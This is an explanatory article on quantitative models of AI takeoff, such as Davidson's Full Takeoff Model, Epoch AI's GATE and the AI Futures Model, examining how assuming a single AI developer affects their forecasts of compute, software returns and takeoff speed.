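# The single-developer assumption in quantitative models of AI takeoff

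## What takeoff models calculate and where the number of developers enters

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from doing a modest share of cognitive work to far exceeding human ability. A quantitative takeoff model uses equations to forecast how fast AI will improve once AI systems do a growing part of AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The equations came much later, mostly from economics, where growth theorists had long studied how research effort turns into better technology.

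The best-known of these models make the single-developer assumption, treating AI progress as the work of one actor. Some add up the computing power and researchers of the whole world, while others follow one company and leave out its rivals. In practice, several companies in the United States and China train leading AI systems, each with its own chips, staff and secrets. How much error the assumption causes depends on where the single actor's resources enter the calculation.

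### Inputs and outputs

The main inputs to takeoff models are compute (the computing power of AI chips, which developers use to train and run models and test research ideas), the number of researchers, and the efficiency of the algorithms. The outputs are dates or speeds. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives dates for milestones such as the "Automated Coder", a system able to replace a project's entire coding staff. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the day AI has taken over all of an AI company's research, and calculate how many years'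 worth of progress, at the recent rate, would happen in one year.

Nobody knows the inputs precisely, so modellers run the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, and report the spread of results. That spread reflects only uncertainty about the inputs they vary, so if every run assumes one developer, it leaves out any uncertainty about what several developers would do.

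Most of these models combine chips and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute: physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. For the largest training run in the world, Davidson writes:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

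Suppose a developer triples its spending while chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar and algorithms become twice as efficient. Effective compute then rises twelvefold, a little more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

This concept is convenient, but *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy by the research institute Epoch AI, concedes that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension. It also obscures a difference between chips and algorithms that matters more when considering the number of developers. A chip that one company is using is unavailable to its rivals, whereas an algorithm can run in every data centre at once if enough people know it. Dividing an industry among competitors therefore always divides the chips, but it divides the algorithms only as far as the competitors keep them secret.

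### The feedback loop

Unlike an ordinary extrapolation, a takeoff model contains a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in two parts: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and this workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) expresses the first part as a formula, in which AI labour equals the compute that runs the AI researchers multiplied by their computational efficiency. Doubling the efficiency therefore lets the same chips do twice as much research work.

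A software intelligence explosion happens when such a loop makes progress accelerate through better software, without more chips. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would produce one, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that they need not. The paper gives each link in the loop an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%, and multiplies the elasticities along the loop to find its strength. If any link is weak, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, the loop still runs but progress does not accelerate.

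### The standard equation

The usual way to write this down adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version of Davidson and Houlden, leaving out constants that only set the units of labour and compute, it reads:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is its rate of improvement. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when some other improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the copies would. R is research input, which combines L, the labour of human or AI researchers, with C, the compute available for experiments. The constant a sets the overall pace, and modellers choose it so that the equation starts from a realistic rate of progress. Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β.

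The exponent α sets the relative weight of labour and compute. If α is 0.5, a developer that doubles its researchers without adding chips for experiments raises R by a factor of only 1.41. Multiplying the two inputs also implies that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute, which Davidson and Houlden flag as an important assumption. If researchers can do little without experiments, extra AI labour helps a developer that is short of chips much less than the equation implies, and a small share of the world's compute is a bigger disadvantage.

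λ, the parallel-research exponent, measures how much the pace of progress rises with research input at one time. At 0.6, doubling R raises the pace 2^0.6 = 1.52 times, not twice. Ten times the input gives about four times the pace. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and Chan and colleagues give two reasons for it: researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, and some valuable work is hard to do in parallel. The equation puts both into one number, although they need not respond in the same way when an industry splits up. Managers inside a company can see that two teams are working on the same idea and reassign one of them. Nobody can do that across companies that hide their research. A value of λ that suits one organisation may thus be wrong for five, and Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for its value in the first place.

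β describes how improvements become harder to find as software gets better. Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate, a · R^λ · S^(−β). With β at 0.25, each doubling of software lowers the growth rate by about 16% if research input stays where it was. To keep growth steady, research input has to rise by about a third for every doubling.

Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software, and the two effects pull against each other. A doubling of S doubles L, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα) = 2^0.3, or 1.23. Harder ideas multiply it by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84. The product is about 1.035, so each doubling of software takes roughly 3% less time than the one before. Whether progress accelerates at all depends on the ratio

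r = λα/β

which is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 at the central values. This ratio is the returns to software research: how many times software doubles when cumulative research input, counted in labour, doubles. Above 1, self-improving AI speeds up over time; below 1, it slows down. Raise β to 0.4 and r falls to 0.75, with each doubling taking about 7% longer than the last. Taken literally, an r that stays above 1 sends software to infinity in finite time, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling and let r decline to zero as software approaches it. (The letter is not standard. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, a different quantity that also has its threshold at 1.)

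Neither the amount of compute nor the number of developers appears in r. A developer with fewer chips starts at a slower pace, but according to this equation its progress accelerates or fades exactly as it would with more. This holds only if its chip supply stays constant and the exponents are the same whether the industry is divided or united. The earlier discussion of λ gives a reason to doubt the second condition.

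### Three meanings of "one developer"

The weakest form of the single-developer assumption is that the world's resources can be added together. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model makes this assumption. It tracks the world's total compute, assigns a fraction of it to the largest training run, and uses one level of software for everyone, so a discovery made anywhere is immediately available everywhere. Spending follows assumed growth rates, and Davidson lists the omission of actors' own incentives to invest as one of the model's limitations.

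An ideal planner is a stronger assumption, because the single actor also decides how much to spend. In *GATE*, a benevolent planner chooses saving and investment for the entire economy to maximise people's consumption over time. Epoch AI says it used a planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", which it leaves for later work. That is a fair reason for a first model, but the resulting investment path is the best one under the model's assumptions, and competing companies may choose a different one. An optional setting partly accounts for this by making the planner undervalue the benefits of research that go to others.

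The remaining meaning of "single developer" is one company modeled without its rivals. Davidson and Houlden model fully automated research inside one AI developer with constant compute, and the AI Futures Project builds its forecast around a single "AGI project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across cognitive work). In both models, no rival competes with the company for chips or customers or supplies it with ideas.

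A reader cannot tell from the equations alone which meaning applies. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economic output in their model can stand for a country's GDP or for the revenue of a single AI firm. The meaning depends on the numbers a modeller puts in and on how readers interpret the result. Someone who applies a pooled forecast to the leading company credits it with chips and discoveries that belong to others. A forecast for one isolated company understates the ideas available to it, since real companies learn from their competitors.

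### How several developers could change the result

When there are several developers, they have to divide the world's AI compute. Each developer's compute share, s, is the fraction it can use, and this limits the size of its training runs. The share also limits research, because a developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and, once AI does the research, fewer AI researchers. Because λ is below 1, a smaller share slows a developer's research less than proportionally.

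Companies may also duplicate each other's work. If two companies each spend a month finding the same improvement in training, a pooled model counts two months of research input, but the world gains only one month's worth of new ideas. The amount of wasted effort depends on how similar the companies' research programmes are. Rivals that pursue different approaches could waste little, and might even find things that a single organisation with one plan would miss.

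The spread of ideas between developers, however, counteracts both of those losses. The spillover, σ, is the fraction of one developer's research progress that its rivals also gain, whether from published papers, from staff who change employers or from studying a released product. Each developer has only its own discoveries when σ is 0, while at a σ of 1 with no delay, all developers draw on one body of software, as in the pooled models, though their chips remain divided. The length of the delay, called the diffusion lag, also matters, because a follower that needs a year to catch up may be far behind if progress is accelerating. The lag affects the concentration of power as much as it affects speed. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while "no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A high spillover can speed up the industry as a whole and make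 its leader less dominant.

Competition also changes companies' incentives to invest, though it is uncertain whether they would invest more or less as a result. A company may spend more, and sooner, than a planner would because it fears losing to a rival, or it may spend less because it expects rivals to copy its results. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a growing firm can buy more chips without much effect on their price, which is reasonable for one firm but much less so for several large firms expanding at the same time. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company never pauses to understand its systems, check their safety or assess legal risk, but a company's willingness to pause may depend heavily on how close behind it believes its nearest competitor is.

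## Two models that pool the whole world: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) both pool the whole world, which does little harm when forecasting some quantities. A forecast of the world's chip supply barely depends on who buys the chips, because chip factories can expand only so fast however many customers they have. A forecast of the largest training run depends much more on who buys them, because a single developer normally has to gather the chips for it.

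### From world output to automated tasks

The Full Takeoff Model moves forward in small time steps. Epoch AI programmed it, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs. Each step begins with world output, about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote. A fraction of that output buys compute, and the new chips join those already in use. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the long text behind the published summary, gives the two equations:

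world compute next year = world compute this year + (world output × fraction spent on compute × FLOP per dollar)

compute in the largest run = world compute × fraction used in the largest run

The model multiplies the physical compute of the largest training run by the level of software to get the run's effective compute, which determines what AI can do. In Davidson's central case, a run equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10^36 produces AI that can perform all of them. Automating a task also requires enough chips in the world to run AI systems in place of everyone who does it. AI then takes over part of software research, hardware research and the wider economy. As a result, software, FLOP per dollar and world output all rise faster, and the next step begins from these higher levels.

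| Quantity | Whose total | Davidson's figures |
|---|---|---|
| World output | The world's | Grows 3% a year before AI adds to it |
| Spending on compute | The world's | Grows 22% a year once investors grasp AI's value |
| Stock of compute | The world's | About 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year in 2022, perhaps wrong by a factor of ten |
| Fraction used in the largest run | One developer's | About 1 in 10,000 in 2022, with a ceiling near 10% |
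| Software | One level for everyone | Doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research |
| Human research input | The world's | Later grows 25% a year for software and 17% for hardware |
| Compute for AI software researchers | The world's | Rises quickly to 10% or more of the stock |

Only the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run depends on how those chips are divided among developers. Once someone has trained the best system, in the model it can run on the world's entire pool of chips, whereas real rivals would keep running their own weaker systems on their own chips.

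One of Davidson's illustrations combines the whole world's research effort with a single developer's chips. It estimates that the world has 20,000 good AI software researchers by multiplying DeepMind's staff by 20. If these people double the quality of software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson supposes that a doubling will take a hundred times more effort, 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI can do all cognitive tasks. A four-month training run of 10^32 FLOP on a single cluster needs so many chips that a tenth of them could afterwards run 100 million AI researchers. With that many researchers, simple division gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson allows a month. That combination makes sense only if the developer already has everyone else's discoveries (a spillover of 1).

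### The wake-up ramp

Davidson expects investment to surge when governments, technology companies and investors "wake up" to what AI could be worth. In the model, the whole world wakes up at once, when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Spending on the largest training run then grows at a continuous rate of 97% a year, which multiplies it by e^0.97, or 2.6, every year. Of this, 22 points come from growth in the world's spending on chips and 75 points from the rising fraction of those chips used in one run. When that fraction reaches its ceiling, growth falls to 22%, which multiplies spending by 1.25 every year.

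The 22% is an estimate of how fast factories could expand if money were no obstacle. Davidson based it on the growth of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, the time needed to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War. There is less evidence for the 75%. It amounts to a tenfold rise in the fraction every three years, but elsewhere in the *Takeoff speeds report* Davidson guesses at a tenfold rise every two years, which is about 110%. Davidson also estimates that the fraction grew even faster between 2012 and 2018, at 150% a year.

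A fraction that rises this fast has consequences for who owns the chips. It is the product of the developer's compute share, s, and the part of its own yearly compute that it puts into the run. From a level of 1 in 10,000, a developer can raise the fraction a long way by committing more of the chips it already has. Near the ceiling this no longer works. Davidson illustrates the 10% as 30% of the world's compute running for four months, which requires a developer with s of at least 0.3. If it kept half of its chips for customers and experiments, it would need 0.6. (The shares that companies have actually held since 2023 come later.)

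A smaller share limits a developer to a smaller maximum training run. With s at 0.15, a developer that ran all its chips for four months would reach 5%, so its largest run would be half the size, or 0.3 orders of magnitude smaller. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out AI's own help with research, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after the ramp. Making up the shortfall would then take about nine months, or less if AI is already speeding up research. That delay is noticeable next to a three-year takeoff, but it would not turn a fast takeoff into a slow one.

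The division of chips matters most in the fastest scenarios. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, which published the study, Davidson attributes takeoffs of under a year mainly to two causes. One is that AI may already be doing much of AI research when takeoff begins. The other is a small gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do them all, combined with plenty of room to raise the fraction of chips used for the largest training run. Davidson pictures one large actor making a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output, then training a system with 100 times more compute than any before it.

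Two rivals cannot both buy most of Nvidia's output. If they bid against each other, prices rise and each gets fewer chips than it planned for. Davidson deliberately excludes these price rises and counts only the real quantity of chips. That is reasonable for the world total, but it leaves unexplained how one buyer could outbid the rest, and some of the model's fastest takeoffs depend on that concentration of chips. Those takeoffs become less likely if rivals scale up their own training runs early, because less of the world's compute is then left for any one developer to acquire.

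### Why λ drops out of the forecast

Davidson's model accounts for duplicated research only through the parallel-research exponent, λ. But an appendix shows that λ has no effect on the forecast as long as research input grows steadily.

The argument follows from the standard equation, dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), with research input R taken as a whole. Moving all the terms in S to one side and adding up over time gives

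S ∝ (cumulative total of R^λ)^(1/β)

If R grows at a steady rate g, then R^λ grows at λg, and in the long run so does its cumulative total. The level of technology therefore grows at

growth of S = (λ/β) · g

A modeller can obtain λ/β by dividing the past growth rate of technology by the past growth rate of research input. Multiplying that ratio by the expected growth rate of input gives a forecast of technology growth, so the modeller doesn't need to know λ and β separately.

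Davidson's figures for hardware show the cancellation at work. Between 2006 and 2022 the computing power that a dollar could buy in graphics chips grew at 28% a year, while cumulative research spending grew at 5.4%, a ratio of 5.2. Someone who believes that λ is 1 will conclude that β is 0.19. Someone who believes that half the benefit of extra parallel effort is lost, and sets λ at 0.5, will conclude that β is 0.096. Both forecast that if research spending grows at 17% a year, computing power per dollar will eventually grow at 88%. The same holds for whether software progress can accelerate without more chips, because the condition is that λ/β exceeds 1, and the historical record fixes that ratio directly. (Davidson's appendix uses the letter r for 1/β alone, so it differs from the r of Davidson and Houlden, which includes λ.)

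The cancellation fails when the growth of input changes, as it does after wake-up. Suppose spending on hardware research has long grown at 5% a year and suddenly starts growing at 17%. Computing power per dollar was improving at 26% a year. Five years later it improves at 44% a year if λ is 1, but only 34% if λ is 0.5. Both rates eventually reach 88%, but with a low λ the old research makes up more of the cumulative total, so the change takes longer to show. In the Open Philanthropy summary, the penalty for parallel research ranks third among the inputs that most affect takeoff speed, behind the compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap. So λ matters in the simulation, but it describes the whole world's research and stays fixed throughout.

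A ratio fitted to past totals cannot be used to predict what would happen if the number of developers changed. Suppose that half of all research effort has always gone into repeating what rivals had already found. Useful input is then half of measured input but grows at the same rate, so the historical ratio is the same as it would be without duplication. If the developers merged and stopped repeating each other's work, useful input would immediately double. With a ratio of 1.25, input growing at 20% a year and λ set to 1 for simplicity, software growth would jump from 25% to 50% a year. It would then fall back towards 25%, and software would end up 2^1.25, or 2.4, times better than without the merger. The fitted model would instead predict that growth stays at 25% a year.

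The historical data also come from an unusually open period. For software, Davidson measured research input by counting people who published computer vision papers, and measured progress by how quickly the compute requirement for matching an older image-recognition system fell. This gave a ratio of about 2.5, which Davidson halved to 1.25 because progress towards more general AI might be harder. Researchers who publish can build on each other's work, so the ratio reflects a time of high spillover. A laboratory that keeps its findings secret, among rivals that do the same, may get less progress from the same growth in effort. The halving did not account for secrecy, though the wide range of values in the simulations (0.8 to 5) may cover both difficulty and secrecy.

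### Fewer actors as an outcome

Davidson discusses the number of developers only as something that takeoff affects. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so fewer actors would matter and one would be more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The report adds that if software improves by several orders of magnitude within months of full automation, a small lead in time could become a very large one in capability.

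The argument that a faster takeoff leaves fewer developers able to keep up is plausible, but the equations have no link from the number of developers back to takeoff speed. A user therefore cannot test whether having fewer developers would speed up takeoff. In reality, faster takeoff and a smaller number of developers could reinforce each other. If a leader's growing revenue lets it buy a larger share of the world's chips, it can train larger systems, which perform better and raise its revenue again.

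### The dates, and what moved them

In 2023 the model's median date for AI able to automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. Its median takeoff, from AI able to automate 20% of tasks to AI able to automate all of them, lasted about three years. In the middle 80% of runs, takeoff lasted between ten months and twelve and a half years. These results are now useful mainly as a record of what the model's inputs implied. The inputs date from around 2022, when the largest known training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and yearly sales of AI chips were probably about $20 billion.

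The forecast date depended most on the compute needed for full automation. Davidson's main runs drew this figure from a distribution based on comparisons with biological brains and evolution, with a median near 10^36 FLOP. Lowering the median to about 10^31 made the date almost ten years earlier, in late 2033, and shortened the median takeoff to 1.7 years. Letting AI systems make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer made the central estimate about five years earlier, and doubling the assumed returns to software research made it about three years earlier. All of these variations still pooled the whole world, so the range of dates doesn't account for different numbers of developers.

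### GATE: one planner, one training run

Pooling goes further in *GATE*. Davidson's model puts at most about a tenth of the world's compute into the largest run, but in *GATE* all the compute that the world devotes to training adds to a single run:

growth of the largest run = world compute allocated to training

The paper justifies this by arguing that training budgets grow so quickly that the latest additions dominate the total, so it does not matter whether training happens continuously or in separate runs. This is a good argument for successive runs, but it does not cover several developers training their own systems at the same time.

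The size of the error can be estimated from *GATE*, in which the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute above a threshold. If the best-equipped developer does only a quarter of the world's training, its run is smaller than the pooled run by a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. If full automation is four orders of magnitude above the threshold, and almost no tasks were automated at the start, the share of tasks that AI can do at that moment is about 15 percentage points lower than with the pooled run. The lag equals the time training compute takes to grow fourfold.

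Pooling also leaves out largely duplicate training. A trained system can be copied onto any number of chips without being trained again, so a planner for the whole world needs to do the training for each advance only once. Competing companies each train similar systems, which ties up chips that could be used for other work.

At every moment *GATE*'s planner divides world output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. It also decides how much compute goes to training and how much to running AI systems. The total that it maximises is

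∫ e^(−(δ−n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, δ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (the paper calls it β), n is the growth rate of the labour force, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Investment is "optimal" when shifting another dollar from consumption to any of the four uses would not raise the total. The dollar amount that meets this condition depends on the model's settings, and is higher if the planner is more patient and lower if chip production is slower.

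*GATE*'s treatment of chip production shows an advantage of modeling the whole world. The model makes rapid expansion disproportionately expensive, with a cost exponent above 2. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the exponent is 3 and the model's other cost parameter is one year. Expanding the world's stock of chips by half within a year then costs 0.79 times what the existing stock would cost at ordinary prices. Doubling the stock costs 2.33 times as much as the existing stock, so the second half of the expansion is almost twice as expensive as the first. A model of one company can easily leave this out, because the company's rivals are also expanding and all of them rely on the same factories.

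In GATE's basic form, the planner also knows exactly how much compute it takes to automate each share of tasks. It invests knowing that full automation will come, which no company or investor can know. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain and lets it learn from events, which should lower or delay investment, according to the paper. If companies spend less than the basic model recommends, the reason may therefore be uncertainty about the future, and the gap is weak evidence about competition.

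In *GATE* too, two settings largely determine when and how suddenly automation arrives. Users of the online version choose how much compute full automation requires and how wide the gap before it is. The model calculates the share of tasks already automated from the share of world output spent on compute. Entering a higher figure for current spending should therefore raise that initial share, whoever does the spending.

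The paper suggests that the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive. That is doubtful, because training has a large fixed cost and copying the trained model is nearly free, which tends to favour a few big firms. Even in competitive markets, according to the paper, the basic model is likely to overstate investment, because the planner, unlike a private firm, counts the benefits that research brings to others.

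The optional setting that makes the planner undervalue those benefits is called the "R&D wedge", ξ. At a ξ of 3, the planner acts as though only a third of its research spending had any effect. If λ is also 0.6, the return it perceives on the last dollar falls to 3^(−0.6), or 52%, of the true return. With everything else held fixed, it would cut research spending by about four-fifths. Even a moderate wedge can therefore change the result a great deal, and the paper lists the wedge's size among the model's highly uncertain inputs.

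The wedge captures one effect of competition, the reluctance to pay for discoveries that others will copy. It applies to hardware and software research but not to chip purchases, so the model does not represent a company that buys chips early for fear of a rival. The paper acknowledges that the planner "may mischaracterize the pace and pattern of AI progress" and that the model cannot show how a concentrated market would affect decisions to release or withhold new systems. It proposes adding competition among a few large firms in a later version. That version would need a new rule for investment, a way to split the single training run among firms, and an assumption about how much of each firm's software the others can use.

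## Two models of a single company's software progress

In a pooled model, every developer can use every discovery. The models by Davidson and Houlden and by the AI Futures Project instead follow one company, so they should ideally use data on a single company's research effort and the progress it produces. Companies publish little of this data, so both models rely on measurements of the whole field. How well these measurements fit a single company depends on how much it learns from others.

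### From full automation to years of progress

Davidson and Houlden define the AI that takes over a company's research as 30 systems for each human researcher replaced, each with the same ability as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour immediately rises 900-fold, while the company's supply of chips stays the same.

Progress speeds up by much less than 900 times. With the central values in the standard equation (λ of 0.6 and α of 0.5), having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because the λ penalty applies only to extra researchers working side by side. The combined factor is about 15. Survey replies from five AI researchers imply a factor of 10 for software, or 28 when they estimated each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden settle on 8, with a range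 from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easiest gains.

Running the model with all inputs at their central values shows where the headline results come from. The central estimate is that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days. The limit of what software can achieve is estimated to be 11 years of progress away, which the model converts into 44 doublings. The returns to software research, r, start at 1.2 and fall by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the limit. After eight doublings, in the third month, r is already below 1. The doubling time shrinks to just under ten days, then lengthens to about a month by the end of the year. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year.

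That is six and a half years of software progress at the old rate of four doublings a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, so it counts as a little over three years of AI progress overall.

They then ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from their ranges. Three or more years of progress fit into one year in 57% of runs, and ten or more years in 18%, which they round to about 60% and 20%. For four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. Fitting ten years of progress into one year requires a distant limit and an r that stays favourable until software is close to that limit.

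The central result depends mostly on the initial speed-up, a factor of 8, and on the pace that it multiplies. If software had kept doubling every 11 days, it would have doubled 32 times in the year instead of 26. Acceleration therefore adds nothing over the year as a whole, because the later slowdown outweighs the early gain.

The three-month doubling time is based on progress across many developers, who have been reading each other's papers and hiring each other's staff. It starts from Epoch AI's field-wide estimate that the efficiency of AI training doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, then to three because more efficient training also produces more capable AI.

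Suppose, as an illustration, that half of the improvements a company has been using came from outside. When it automates its research, only its own half speeds up eightfold. If it loses access to outside ideas at the same moment, it moves at 4 times the old pace, and the central run gives about 2.2 years of AI progress in the first year. If outsiders carry on as before and it still learns from them, the pace is 4.5 times the old one and the result about 2.4 years. It reaches the full factor of 8, and the 3.3 years that go with it, only if outside ideas also arrive eight times as fast. (These figures assume that the whole path slows in proportion to the starting pace.)

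The result of a model without rivals therefore best fits a company whose rivals automate their research at about the same time and keep few secrets. If only one company has automated its research, the central figure is probably too high for that company. The size of the error depends on the share of its ideas that come from outside, which nobody has measured well.

In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually, and the company's computing power grows 4,096-fold over five years, or more than fivefold each year, before levelling off. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, although part of the increase comes from a higher r and a more distant limit. This version does not distinguish between chips that add to the world's supply and chips that competitors would otherwise have bought.

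### How a figure for computer vision became r

The estimate of r has a similar origin. It starts from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI, who present it as a survey of methods with several types of software as test cases.

For computer vision, the measure of progress was the computing power needed for a given performance, which halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The measure of effort was the number of different authors who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Dividing the rate of progress by the growth rate of effort gives 1.45. A Bayesian estimate with a very wide prior gives a median of 1.44, with a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42.

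This is weak evidence, because the only output data is a single average growth rate. In an accompanying article, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep detailed records of their tests. The estimate of r for Stockfish was 0.83, just below the threshold for acceleration. Simply dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times as much, so that method can be badly wrong.

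Davidson and Houlden take 1.4 as their starting point and adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Computer vision, 2012 to 2022 | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers also improve AI after the main training run | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
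| Multiply by 9/16 | Larger hardware no longer opens up easy new gains | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns worsen as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments account for the differences between image recognition and AI in general, between growing and fixed computing power, and between the past and about 2030. They don't account for the difference between a whole field and a single company. The original ratio relates the effort of everyone who published to the best progress any of them achieved, while the simulation relates one company's AI labour to the progress of that company's own software.

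### What changes inside one company

A company's smaller size relative to the field does not by itself change r, because the formula does not include size. The problem arises when the company's own effort grows but the flow of ideas from outside does not.

Let φ be the weight of a company's own research in its progress, and 1 − φ the weight of outside research. If the two multiply together, as labour and compute do in the standard equation, and outside research stays at its old level, the company's own returns are

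r(company) = φ · r(field)

If r is 1.2 for the field, the company's r is below 1 when φ is below 0.83. A weight of about one-sixth on outside ideas is therefore enough to change the company's progress from accelerating to slowing.

Multiplication may exaggerate the loss because it implies that a company's own work can never fully replace what others would have found. A company with 900 times its former research labour could probably rediscover much of it. Ideas that mainly take thought should be easy to replace, but those that came from large experiments on other companies' chips would be harder because the company's supply of chips is fixed.

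Outside ideas have mattered in the past. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which relies on "residual connections". These owe much to computer vision research, and a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed them. Ho and Whitfill also mention the counterargument that discoveries made outside the big companies may be much less useful, because they may not work at the scale of the largest models. If so, φ is close to 1 and the field-wide figure needs little correction.

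The error could also be in the other direction. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate using the inputs of a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of 130% a year and its staff at 85%, while the training efficiency of language models improved at 110%. They give compute a weight of about two-thirds, so the combined input grew at 115%. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is then 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

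Here the mismatch is reversed, because the ratio compares one company's effort with progress that drew on everyone's. The number of academic researchers and their computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of the input and raise the ratio. For example, if the combined effort of all contributors had grown at 80% a year, the ratio would be 1.4.

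The same problem affects the computer vision figure, because deep learning was a small field in 2012. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that a narrow count of researchers in a new field can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts lower. The ratio of 1.45 implies the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. If many ideas came from older, slower-growing fields, the true input grew more slowly and the true returns were higher than 1.4.

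A single company might also organise its research better than a field does. If rival groups increasingly repeated each other's work as computer vision became crowded, the field-wide figure includes that growing waste, and a company that coordinates its AI researchers could avoid some of it. The data are too imprecise to test this, because the analysis behind the figure of 1.4 puts λ, the exponent that covers duplicated work, anywhere from 0.3 to 6.

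It is therefore unclear whether the field-wide r is too high or too low for a single company. Davidson and Houlden let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, which is wide enough to cover most of these corrections. But because the range is centred on 1.2, acceleration is still more likely than not, and giving modest weight to outside ideas would be enough to reverse that.

A larger correction may come from compute. Ho and Whitfill argue that if compute has a weight of two-thirds in research and stops growing, only a third of the returns remains. That would reduce their 0.96 to 0.32 and push their other estimates below 1 as well. Davidson and Houlden make the same correction but cut r by only a quarter. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that developers have not been able to run more of these even as their computing power grew. Whether one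 company's progress accelerates depends more on the size of this correction than on the boundary between company and field. Experiments that could settle the disagreement, such as randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets, have yet to be done at scale.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project avoids some of these difficulties by modelling research as a combination of its parts. Its model tracks the staff, chips and software of a single "AGI project", in practice the leading AI company, from the present onwards.

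METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete without failing too often, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The AI Futures Project extends this trend to the length it considers sufficient for its first milestone, an Automated Coder, which may use 5% of the company's compute. The next milestone is an AI that also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

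A reader who discussed the model with its developers summarised the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In simplified form they are:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = research effort · S^(1−β)

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments, and a shortage of either limits it. Extra coders soon run short of chips to test their work on. The developers are very unsure how soon, and their 90% range for the rate of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201. Better taste in choosing experiments helps despite the shortage, because each experiment then yields more progress. The model treats an experiment chosen by one of the very best human researchers as worth 3.7 times one chosen by a median researcher, and lets AI exceed that level as effective compute grows.

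Progress can accelerate through taste alone only if research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. At the central values, each doubling of effective compute brings 0.248 doublings of research taste, while β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, is 0.315. Each doubling of the speed-up from AI therefore takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or 1.2, times as long as the one before. Successive doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, by contrast, progress initially accelerates.

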